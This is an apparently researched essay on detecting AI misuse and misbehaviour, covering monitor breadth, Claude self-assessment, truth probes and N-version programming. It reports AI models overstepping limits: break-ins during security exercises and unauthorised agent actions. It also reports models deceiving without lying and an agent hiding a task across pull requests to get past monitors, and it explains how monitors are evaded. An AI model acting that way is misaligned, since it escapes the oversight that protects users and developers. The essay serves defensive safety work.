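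However, when Anthropic checked its monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth, it found that the classifiers that watch for cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while the broader classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Three cases are far too few to rank the designs, but they suggest that an unforeseen situation doesn't always need a new monitor. Breaking into a computer looks much the same whether or not the model thinks the target is real, and the monitors were already looking for break-ins. Monitors that look for harmful acts should therefore handle unforeseen situations better than monitors that look for specific scenarios.

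Results from a benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also support watching for acts. The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts containing prompt injections and decomposition attacks, which are usually studied separately. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. The guard models in the test had no category for an agent that obeys an injected instruction.

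Monitors that judged the agent's actions did not need such a category. They reached an AUC of 0.99 on injections and 0.95 on decomposition attacks. These scores may be slightly inflated, because one fairly small model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote much of the material, and real agents would probably be more varied. Gemma wrote all of the agent's turns and the tool results in the decomposition transcripts. For the injection transcripts, it continued recordings of earlier agent runs from the point where the malicious instruction arrived.

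Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did little better than guessing on injections, probably in large part because of how the test was designed. The agent receives a malicious instruction in both kinds of transcript, but refuses it in the harmless ones and obeys it in the harmful ones. Several of these monitors read only the user's messages and the tool results, which contain the attack but not the agent's response to it. Such a monitor could be very good at detecting malicious instructions and still be unable to tell whether one had worked.

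These content monitors were general, since they were meant to estimate the probability of any harmful goal. A general overseer can therefore also miss a whole class of danger if its developer has it examine the wrong evidence.

Another way to cover unlisted hazards is to train a monitor on known ones and hope it learns what they have in common. Yang and colleagues tried this with 153,581 training samples and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The samples came from three families of misbehaviour:

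- open violations of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt pulls the model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right
- specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task.

The researchers trained some versions of the monitor on the full set and others on single kinds of misbehaviour, to see whether examples that are easy to produce would help it detect subtler kinds. The gains were mostly limited to misbehaviour similar to the training examples and did not reliably carry over to new strategies. Specification gaming was the hardest family to collect examples of because it is difficult to predict which loopholes a model will find, which also makes it difficult to write a complete list of hazards.

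This result suggests that a narrow monitor trained on past kinds of cheating won't recognise new ones, and that a broad monitor built by pooling many narrow training sets would have the same weakness. But the monitor in this experiment was a very small model, and a large one might generalise better.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

The strongest evidence for breadth comes from a much larger model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude responds to a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also explains its assessment in one sentence.

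At a false-alarm rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority.

Self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory (the KV cache). A separate monitor would have to read everything again. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute Claude uses, while some separate classifiers add nearly a quarter, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

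An experiment in the same article bears on the second premise. Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment, then tested the model on those harms. Its detection rate barely fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and somewhat over 90%.

This result is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found, although the two look opposed. Model size seems to matter a great deal. When Anthropic compared four sizes of model at the same 1% false-alarm rate, the smallest detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The hazards also differ. Fraud was missing from the training data for self-assessment, but a large language model learns from its general training what fraud is and that it is harmful. A loophole that nobody has exploited is missing from both. Anthropic's experiment therefore shows that a capable model can cover hazards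 its developer forgot to train it on, but not that it can cover hazards nobody knows about.

Self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. In one case, it identified a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Child abuse is on any developer's list of hazards, so the other methods must have missed the violations for some reason other than a missing category, such as a specialist monitor that made mistakes or never received the traffic.

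Other findings are better evidence for breadth. Some users were trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models on it. The system was designed to catch misuse by users, but it also found that in some agent applications Claude had taken actions the user had not authorised.

The headline figure of 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it may differ from the true detection rate. If the stronger classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations, self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Its true detection rate is 78% if it also flags 78% of the other 200, but 62% if it flags none of them.

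The lower figure is more likely if the two systems share blind spots, which the training encourages. Claude first learned from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a second stage, Anthropic rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. As 凤凰网 points out, if Mythos Preview misses some kind of harm, Claude probably will too.

The comparison also counts it as a false alarm when self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed. It therefore can't measure the main benefit people hope to get from a broad monitor. To measure that, people would have to read randomly chosen conversations, including ones that no monitor flagged. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, they would have to read 30,000 to find about three.

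A second weakness is that Claude is judging a conversation it took part in. A model that deceived the user could also lie in its assessment, so the method is poorly suited to catching deliberate deception. An honest model may also misjudge the conversation, because whatever misled it is still in its context when it writes the assessment.

The most serious of the break-ins shows how this can happen. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then showed the tool results from the incident to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, but its earlier reasoning had biased it. If a model assessed itself at the end of such a run,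 it would start from that same reasoning.

A separate overseer can still have this problem. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's chain of thought afterwards and look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

### Definitions that are too tight

A monitor can miss a hazard it was built to detect because its definition is narrower than the hazard. Many deception monitors look for lies, meaning statements that the model itself represents as false. But people often deceive without lying. In *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. He replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. His answer was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account there, when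 in fact he had.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether language models can mislead without saying anything false, and whether a lie detector can detect it. The first experiment used 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that was not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

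Berger told three small open models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples. Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 67, where guessing would give about 32. Mistral 7B chose it for only 22. Without the examples, Gemma's total fell to 50, and Llama's fell to 34, which is no better than chance.

For the second experiment, Berger trained truth probes, which are classifiers that try to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. One set of probes learned from single statements. The other learned from the same statements placed in short conversations, as answers to questions. Berger then tested both on the honest, false and misleading answers from the first experiment:

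| Model | Probe learned from | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversations | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conversations | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Conversations | 65% | 82% | 19% |

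The probes trained on single statements were significantly worse at detecting misleading truths than lies in all three models. They flagged about half of the misleading answers, but also 18% to 28% of the honest ones. That is too many false alarms for any operator to accept, and a stricter threshold would reduce every figure in the table.

Training the probes on conversations raised detection of misleading truths by 16 to 26 percentage points and reduced false alarms, even though Berger had added no misleading truths to the training data. The Mistral results deserve less weight because that model's probes correctly classified only 61% to 66% of ordinary statements. Berger suggests that the conversational probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. They may instead just react to answers that don't fit the question, as in the hippopotamus example, in which case an agent whose misleading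 answers fit the question better would be harder to catch.

The results of the second experiment also call for caution because the models were processing answers that Berger had supplied, without any instruction to deceive. They show how the probes respond to misleading text, but a model that was planning to mislead someone might have other traces of that plan in its activations. Probes trained on the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions, like those of Natarajan and colleagues, are meant to detect such traces, so their target is broader than falsehood.

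A developer can broaden what a general overseer looks for by asking it whether the agent has misled anyone by any means. This causes more false alarms, because every summary leaves something out and many harmless answers are incomplete. The overseer also needs the relevant facts. A reader of the Bronston transcript could notice that Bronston had answered a question about himself with a fact about his company, but couldn't tell whether he was hiding anything without seeing his bank records.

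### Harm spread over many steps

A monitor that scores each action separately can miss a harmful project even when the project fits its definition of harm. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous agent is twice as likely as a harmless one to take a certain kind of slightly odd step. After one such step, the chance that the agent is dangerous is still only about 2 in 10,000, and a monitor that scores each step separately never gets past that figure. A monitor that combines ten such steps gets to about 9%, if the steps are independent evidence, because each step doubles the odds and ten doublings multiply them by 1,024.

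The calculation exaggerates how fast suspicion should grow, because real steps are rarely independent. An agent with one unusual but harmless assignment may take ten odd steps in a row. But the calculation still shows why a monitor needs some way to add up weak evidence.

Giving the monitor more text may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hills and colleagues on an agent that spread a hidden task over several pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The agent got past monitors that were only given more of the history. Only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. A developer could add such a record to a narrow monitor or a general overseer, and either would have the same gap without it.

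Even a monitor that recognises the whole project may flag it too early or too late. The timing measure that Pramod and colleagues use does not count such alarms. If a monitor flags 40% of harmful transcripts too early, 20% too late and 30% in time, its ordinary detection rate is 90% but its timely detection rate is 30%.

Some monitors could separate harmful decomposition-attack transcripts from harmless ones very well, with an AUC of 0.95, so a failure to recognise the attacks doesn't fully explain the poor timing. The period in which an alarm would count wasn't especially short either, with a median length of ten messages, compared with two in prompt injections.

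It is debatable whether an early alarm should get no credit. The user in a decomposition attack has a harmful goal from the start, so an operator might be glad to stop the conversation before the agent has done anything wrong. But there is little evidence of that goal so early, and an operator who acts on it will also interrupt honest work. A late alarm cannot prevent a theft that has already happened, but it can still lead to a ban or an investigation.

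Users can also spread a harmful project over many separate conversations, so even a monitor that remembers everything in each one sees only a fragment of the project. To address this, Anthropic groups the flags from self-assessment by organisation every night. According to 凤凰网, accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. Grouping flags can reveal a pattern that no single conversation contains, but the alarm may come hours after the harm. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks immediately, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. A user who sees which messages the system blocks can keep rephrasing them until one gets through.

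### Traffic that no monitor reads

The simplest gap is traffic that a monitor never runs on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker.

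The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers therefore received no record of anything a classifier would have flagged. For eleven months there were no alarms, which from the outside looked the same as if there had been no danger.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5, a general model, read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors testing the model by attacking it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations about knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

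This is reassuring, but mainly about the model's false alarms. The staff read only conversations that had already been flagged, so they couldn't find harmful ones that Sonnet 5 had missed. The review does show one practical advantage of a general model, which is that Anthropic could use it to check unfamiliar old transcripts with only a prompt. But it could do this only after someone had discovered the gap. A general overseer in place of the biological-weapons classifiers would have missed just as much if the same setting had disconnected it.

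Anthropic's earlier risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic had listed the hazard and built a specialist monitor for it, but had left out one of the places where it could occur. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The search for break-ins during security exercises ran into the same problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That set was incomplete. In August, staff gathering transcripts for an outside investigator found others with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as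 web addresses, reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The models in those exercises also ran without the cyber classifiers that would have blocked the three main incidents. Leaving them off was deliberate and is standard in tests of hacking ability, since a classifier that blocks hacking would ruin the test. Developers often have good reasons to switch monitors off for testing, research or internal work, which are also the settings where people use the newest and least understood models.

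An operator can look for such gaps by sending a harmless but alarming test message through every route to the model and checking that the alarm reaches a person. Anthropic's nuclear classifier passed an unplanned test of this kind when it caught the company's own testers. But it is hard to know all the routes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

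Sometimes a promise to customers creates the gap. Some businesses use Claude on the condition that Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations, which makes it hard for Anthropic to connect a series of requests that look harmless individually. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic opened a public test of a tool for these customers in November 2026. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

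## Why separately built detectors miss the same cases

Even a monitor that reads the right traffic and looks for the right hazard will miss some dangerous cases. The third premise in the argument for narrow monitors is that different monitors miss different cases, so one can catch what another misses. Software engineers have tested a very similar idea since the 1970s, using whole programs instead of monitors.

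Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. All the finished versions run on every input, and a voting rule combines their outputs into one, usually by taking the answer that most versions give. The method is adapted from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a part so that one can break without harm. Copying software doesn't protect against mistakes in the code, because every copy contains them. Chen and Avizienis hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

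Avizienis and colleagues hypothesised in a 1985 paper that if teams write versions of a program independently, "errors in their results are uncorrelated" (quoted in Knight and Leveson, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, 1990). Avizienis had also suggested that combining versions nobody had thoroughly tested might produce very reliable software at a lower cost. If the errors were uncorrelated, two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million.

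### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this multiplication is wrong even if the teams work in complete isolation. They consider the pool of all programs that teams might write from a given specification. For any input x, let t(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, so a high t(x) means that x is hard to handle correctly. They model developing a version as drawing one program at random from the pool, and using it as drawing inputs at random from those it will receive in service.

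The result then takes three steps.

1. A randomly developed version fails on a random input with probability E[t], the average of t(x) over all inputs.
2. For one particular input x, the two teams' results are independent, so both versions fail with probability t(x) × t(x), or t(x)².
3. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both versions fail is E[t²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

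The first term, (E[t])², is the result of simple multiplication. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, as is almost always the case, separately developed versions will on average fail together more often than the first term alone would indicate.

For example, let t be 0.5 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. A single version fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025. That is a hundred times the 0.000025 we would get by multiplying their individual failure rates (0.005²). The first version fails only on hard inputs, and on those the second fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.005. In general, if one version has failed, the chance that the other fails too is E[t] + Var(t)/E[t] (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

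The same average failure rate can go with very different rates of joint failure. A single version fails on 0.5% of inputs in every row of this table:

| How difficulty is spread | Two versions fail together on | Compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.005 for every input | 0.0025% of inputs | The same |
| t = 0.05 for 10% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.025% | 10 times as often |
| t = 0.5 for 1% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.25% | 100 times as often |
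| t = 1 for 0.5% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.5% | 200 times as often |

In the last row, every version fails on the same inputs and a second one adds nothing.

Separately built detectors can miss the same cases even if their teams didn't copy each other or have the same teachers. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins, tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Overall, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

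Adding versions still helps in this theory, though more slowly than if failures were independent. In one worked example, no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most 10% of versions fail on any given input. A majority vote among five versions then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

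However, the formula describes an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might produce, and a particular pair may never fail on the same input. Estimating t(x) would also require many versions of the same program, which no ordinary project has. So the theory gives a good reason not to assume independence, but a developer can't use it to measure how far from independence two finished programs are.

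### Different methods of development

If shared failures come from inputs that everyone finds hard, one remedy is to have the teams work so differently that they find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. The teams might have to use different programming languages, for example, or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, tA(x) or tB(x), and the chance that a version from each method fails on the same input is

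E[tA × tB] = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for method B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions built by different methods could fail together less often than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

In a hypothetical case, two groups of inputs each make up 1% of the total. Versions built by method A fail half the time on the first group and never elsewhere, and versions built by method B do the same on the second group. Either kind of version fails on 0.5% of inputs, but a version of one kind never fails together with a version of the other. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.000025, which the covariance of −0.000025 exactly cancels.

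Even without such luck, mixing methods is sensible for a developer who doesn't know which is better. The product tA × tB is never larger than the average of tA² and tB², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than all-A and all-B pairs do on average.

Mixing methods can do harm if one is known to be worse. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very diverse pair can still be less reliable than two versions built by the better method. In the example, two A versions fail together on 0.25% of inputs. A version built by a worse method might make most of its mistakes on other inputs but also fail 60% of the time on the inputs that are hard for A. Paired with an A version, it would fail together with that version on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3%, of inputs.

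Negative covariance also seems to be rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two experiments. The correlation was positive in the field's most famous experiment and negative in one with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

### The missile-interceptor experiment

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write their own version of the same program. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program checks a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. It produces 241 yes-or-no outputs. The specification described what to compute but left the choice of algorithm to the students.

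After the students tested their own work, each version had to pass 200 more tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, chosen to resemble real use, and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. But different versions failed on the same inputs so often that the researchers could reject, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that their failures were independent.

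People have drawn opposite lessons from these data. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, studied pairs with one version from each university. On average, both versions in a pair failed on about 11 inputs in a million. If the versions had failed independently, that figure would have been about 0.36, so joint failures were 30 times as common as independence predicts. But a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, 64 times as often as a pair. Diversity therefore reduced failures in this experiment, though by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

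Neither ratio is safe to apply to another project. Popov and colleagues imagine a better development process that makes every version 100 times more reliable. Pairs would then fail about once in a billion inputs if they always failed 30 times as often as independent versions would, but about once in ten million if they always failed 64 times less often than a single version. No theory predicts which of these rates to expect, if either.

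Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment for years. They argued that it was a small class project with too little testing, and that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were more reliable than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They said the 200 tests were not meant to replace the students' own testing, and that they had kept the number small to avoid removing the faults they were studying. They also noted that one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.

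The critics also preferred UCLA's own experiment because it was larger, with a 64-page specification rather than a six-page one. But both programs were tiny by software industry standards. The longer specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves less room for the versions to differ.

Their other main argument was that the UCLA programmers had rarely made the same mistake. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance from six versions, each written in a different language, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. In their own experiment, versions had failed together because of mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. The number of identical faults is therefore a poor measure of how often versions fail together, and the published UCLA results included no test of independence.

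The UCLA figures also suggest that testing may remove individual mistakes more effectively than shared ones. One identical pair made up about 2% of 82 faults, while another made up 18% of the 11 faults found after acceptance. These counts are very small, but the pattern makes sense because people who overlook a difficult case when writing a program may also overlook it when writing the tests.

The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 versions, developed by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The criticism that all these experiments used students and small programs still stands. Knight and Leveson accepted it and claimed only that independence had failed for the program they studied.

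### The same program written by AI agents

Coding agents make it easy to produce dozens of versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile-interceptor specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these 48 versions on a million random inputs.

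Twenty-seven of the versions never failed. Among the other 21, two or more failed together on 429 inputs. If they failed independently, the expected number would be 115.36. This figure is based on the chance that at least two versions fail on the same input, which is one minus the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from the versions' individual failure rates.

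The gap between the 429 joint failures observed and the 115 predicted understates how alike the failures were. Most of the predicted figure comes from one very poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs and so would have overlapped with the others quite often by chance. If the Rust versions, which don't include it, had failed independently, about five joint failures would be expected among them. Ron and colleagues observed 419.

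Twenty-one versions failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these versions, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The counts imply that 16 versions, spread across all three languages, shared the same 419 failures. Many of the matching pairs also came from different coding tools.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5 because they lie almost on a line. If the permitted radius is 2, a version with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

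Changing the programming language or the coding tool was an attempt to use what Littlewood and Miller call different methods. But a model that misunderstands geometry makes the same mistake in Rust as in Python. The models may have learned this misunderstanding from overlapping training data. The section "Diversity among trained classifiers and language models" discusses errors that language models share.

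Some of the other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Two ways of comparing an angle with a limit are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers under the specification's rounding rule. Ron and colleagues counted a version as failing if its answer differed from their reference program's, so versions that used the other method failed on borderline cases, even though their programmers had arguably read the specification reasonably.

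Voting still helped. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and took a majority vote in each. Mean failures fell from 387.44 per million inputs for single versions to 130.99 for the groups, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions.

Much of this improvement comes from protecting against the one very poor version, which accounts for more than half of the single-version mean. Without that version, the mean would be about 173. The other two members of a group can outvote one bad program, but voting can't correct a mistake that two members share. About a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the 16 matching versions, and every such group fails on all 419 inputs that those versions get wrong.

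Voting among three versions reduced failures far more in the experiments with human programmers:

| Who wrote the versions | Versions | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, three voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 27 | 700 | 40 | About 18 times |
| Students, NASA-led experiment | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | About 30 times |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 48 | 387 | 131 | About 3 times |

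This could mean AI agents' mistakes are more alike than people's, but one program is not enough to establish that. Each combination of model, tool and language also produced only one version, so a second round might have given quite different numbers.

### What carries over to monitors

The theory applies directly to several monitors that look for the same hazard, with t(x) as the share of these monitors that miss dangerous case x. In the earlier example, two monitors that each missed 20% of cases would both miss 4% if their errors were unrelated. Suppose instead that a quarter of the cases are disguised well enough that each gets past 80% of monitors, and that every monitor catches the rest. Each monitor still misses 20% of cases, but two monitors both miss 0.25 × 0.8², or 16%. Adding a third lowers this only to 12.8%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were unrelated.

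However, monitors need not decide by majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues mainly analyse a protection system for an industrial plant, in which either of two channels can order a shutdown on its own. If any monitor can raise an alarm in the same way, adding a monitor can't make the set miss more cases, as it can under majority voting. For example, a case that 60% of monitors miss gets past a single monitor with probability 0.6, a majority of three with probability 0.648, and all three with probability 0.216. Letting any monitor raise the alarm also produces more false alarms. These tend to coincide because some harmless transcripts trigger every monitor, so the total grows more slowly than it would if the errors were unrelated.

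Separate development doesn't protect against a bad definition. If two teams building deception monitors are both told to look for false statements, both monitors will probably miss a misleading truth like Mr Bronston's. For such a case t(x) is close to 1, however differently the teams work. Keeping the teams apart may make this worse. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because isolating the teams would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. Teams that build monitors in isolation likewise can't correct one another's definitions.

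The theory applies less directly to a set of narrow monitors, because they don't share one specification as N-version programs do. It becomes relevant where hazards overlap, as in the earlier example of an agent that copies a database and then lies about it. The exfiltration monitor and the deception monitor are then much like two versions of a program built by different methods.

How much a monitor for one hazard helps catch another depends first on how often the two hazards occur together. Suppose the exfiltration monitor misses 20% of thefts, 30% of thefts involve a lie, and the deception monitor catches 70% of those lies. If these events are independent, the deception monitor catches 21% of the thefts that the exfiltration monitor missed, which lowers the overall miss rate from 20% to 15.8%. A second exfiltration monitor that also missed 20% of thefts, but whose errors were unrelated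 to the first's, would lower it to 4%.

The chance that both monitors miss a case also depends on the covariance between their miss rates across cases, which could be positive or negative. An agent may copy data by an unusual route that the exfiltration monitor struggles to recognise as theft, then lie about it so blatantly that the deception monitor catches it. But both monitors may fail to follow the same long transcript, or accept the same excuse, such as Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation.

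Giving monitors different evidence should reduce this kind of shared failure. Aircraft designers similarly fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. An activation probe and a transcript monitor also use different evidence, and a probe can detect a lie that leaves no sign in the text. But Littlewood and colleagues caution that different sensors don't guarantee independent errors in the software that interprets their readings. If developers train both monitors on the same examples of deception, both may do badly on a kind of deception missing from those examples.

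A cheaper option is to run the same monitor again on a slightly altered input. When a program from the 1986 experiment had failed, Ammann and Knight changed the input slightly and ran the program again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. For a monitor, the change might be to summarise the transcript or to show more or less of it. This could help if some accident of wording caused the miss, but probably not if the monitor lacks the relevant concept.

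An operator can't work out from theory how dependent the monitors' errors are, so they have to measure it by running the monitors on the same dangerous cases and counting shared misses. Two monitors that each miss 40 of 200 cases would share about eight misses if their errors were unrelated. If they share 30, the second monitor catches only ten of the 40 cases the first missed.

The result also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of ordinary cases and 80% of well-disguised ones. In a test where 2% of the cases are well disguised, the second monitor misses only about 20% of the cases the first one misses, so it looks very useful. But if half of the real cases are well disguised, it misses about 72% of the cases the first one misses.

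## Several ordinary detectors or one good one

An operator can find out how much a second monitor would add by counting the cases that both monitors miss. But the money for a second monitor could instead be spent on improving the first. Aircraft makers have faced the same choice with flight software and decided differently. Littlewood and colleagues note that Airbus used diverse versions of the software in its A320, A330 and A340, while Boeing decided against doing so for the 777.

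Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, came down on the side of diversity. He concluded that diverse channels running in parallel were significantly superior even to the state of the art, especially where failures are expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, set out his reasoning and attacked its key assumption. The argument has five steps:

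1. A budget that pays for one state-of-the-art program could instead pay for three programs of ordinary quality.
2. The state-of-the-art program fails less often than an ordinary one, by some factor s.
3. Three ordinary programs with a majority vote also fail less often than one of them, by some factor v, even though they share some failures.
4. In practice v is larger than s, so the three ordinary programs are the better purchase.
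5. As the individual programs improve, v grows, so the case for three programs is strongest where the reliability target is highest.

If an ordinary program fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, then with s = 5 and v = 19, the state-of-the-art program fails on 200 and the voting system on about 53.

The first step is harder to check than it looks. Three programs must be coded separately but can share one set of requirements. But those requirements must be clearer, someone has to design the voting, and the teams need coordinating. Improving a single program also gets more expensive as it gets better. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, so removing one barely improves reliability. In a separate experiment, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, and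 cutting one program's failures by 70% could well cost more than writing it twice.

The fifth step certainly holds for programs that fail independently. If each fails with probability p, at least two of three fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is close to 3p² when p is small. So v is about p/(3p²), or 1/(3p). For programs that fail once in 1,000 inputs, v is about 333, and for programs that fail once in 10,000, it is about 3,333. Hatton accepted that real programs share failures, and assumed only that v still grows as p falls, though more slowly.

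### What happens as the programs improve

Littlewood and colleagues checked this assumption against two experiments. For the 27 missile-interceptor programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, they compared the average single version with the average of all possible groups of three. A single version failed about 19 times as often. They then imitated a better development process by removing the worst version, recalculating, and repeating:

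| Worst versions removed | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, three voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 32 | 11 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The ratio falls at first because the worst version accounts for about half of the failures, and voting is very good at overruling one bad program. It then climbs, as Hatton expected, but erratically. The final 92 rests on very little evidence, because the figures imply that only four inputs in a million made two of the remaining twelve versions fail together.

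The second set of data came from the NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, published by Eckhardt and colleagues in 1991. They ran the programs in six conditions, with different simulated sensor failures:

| Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, three voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2.13 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.89 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.38 |
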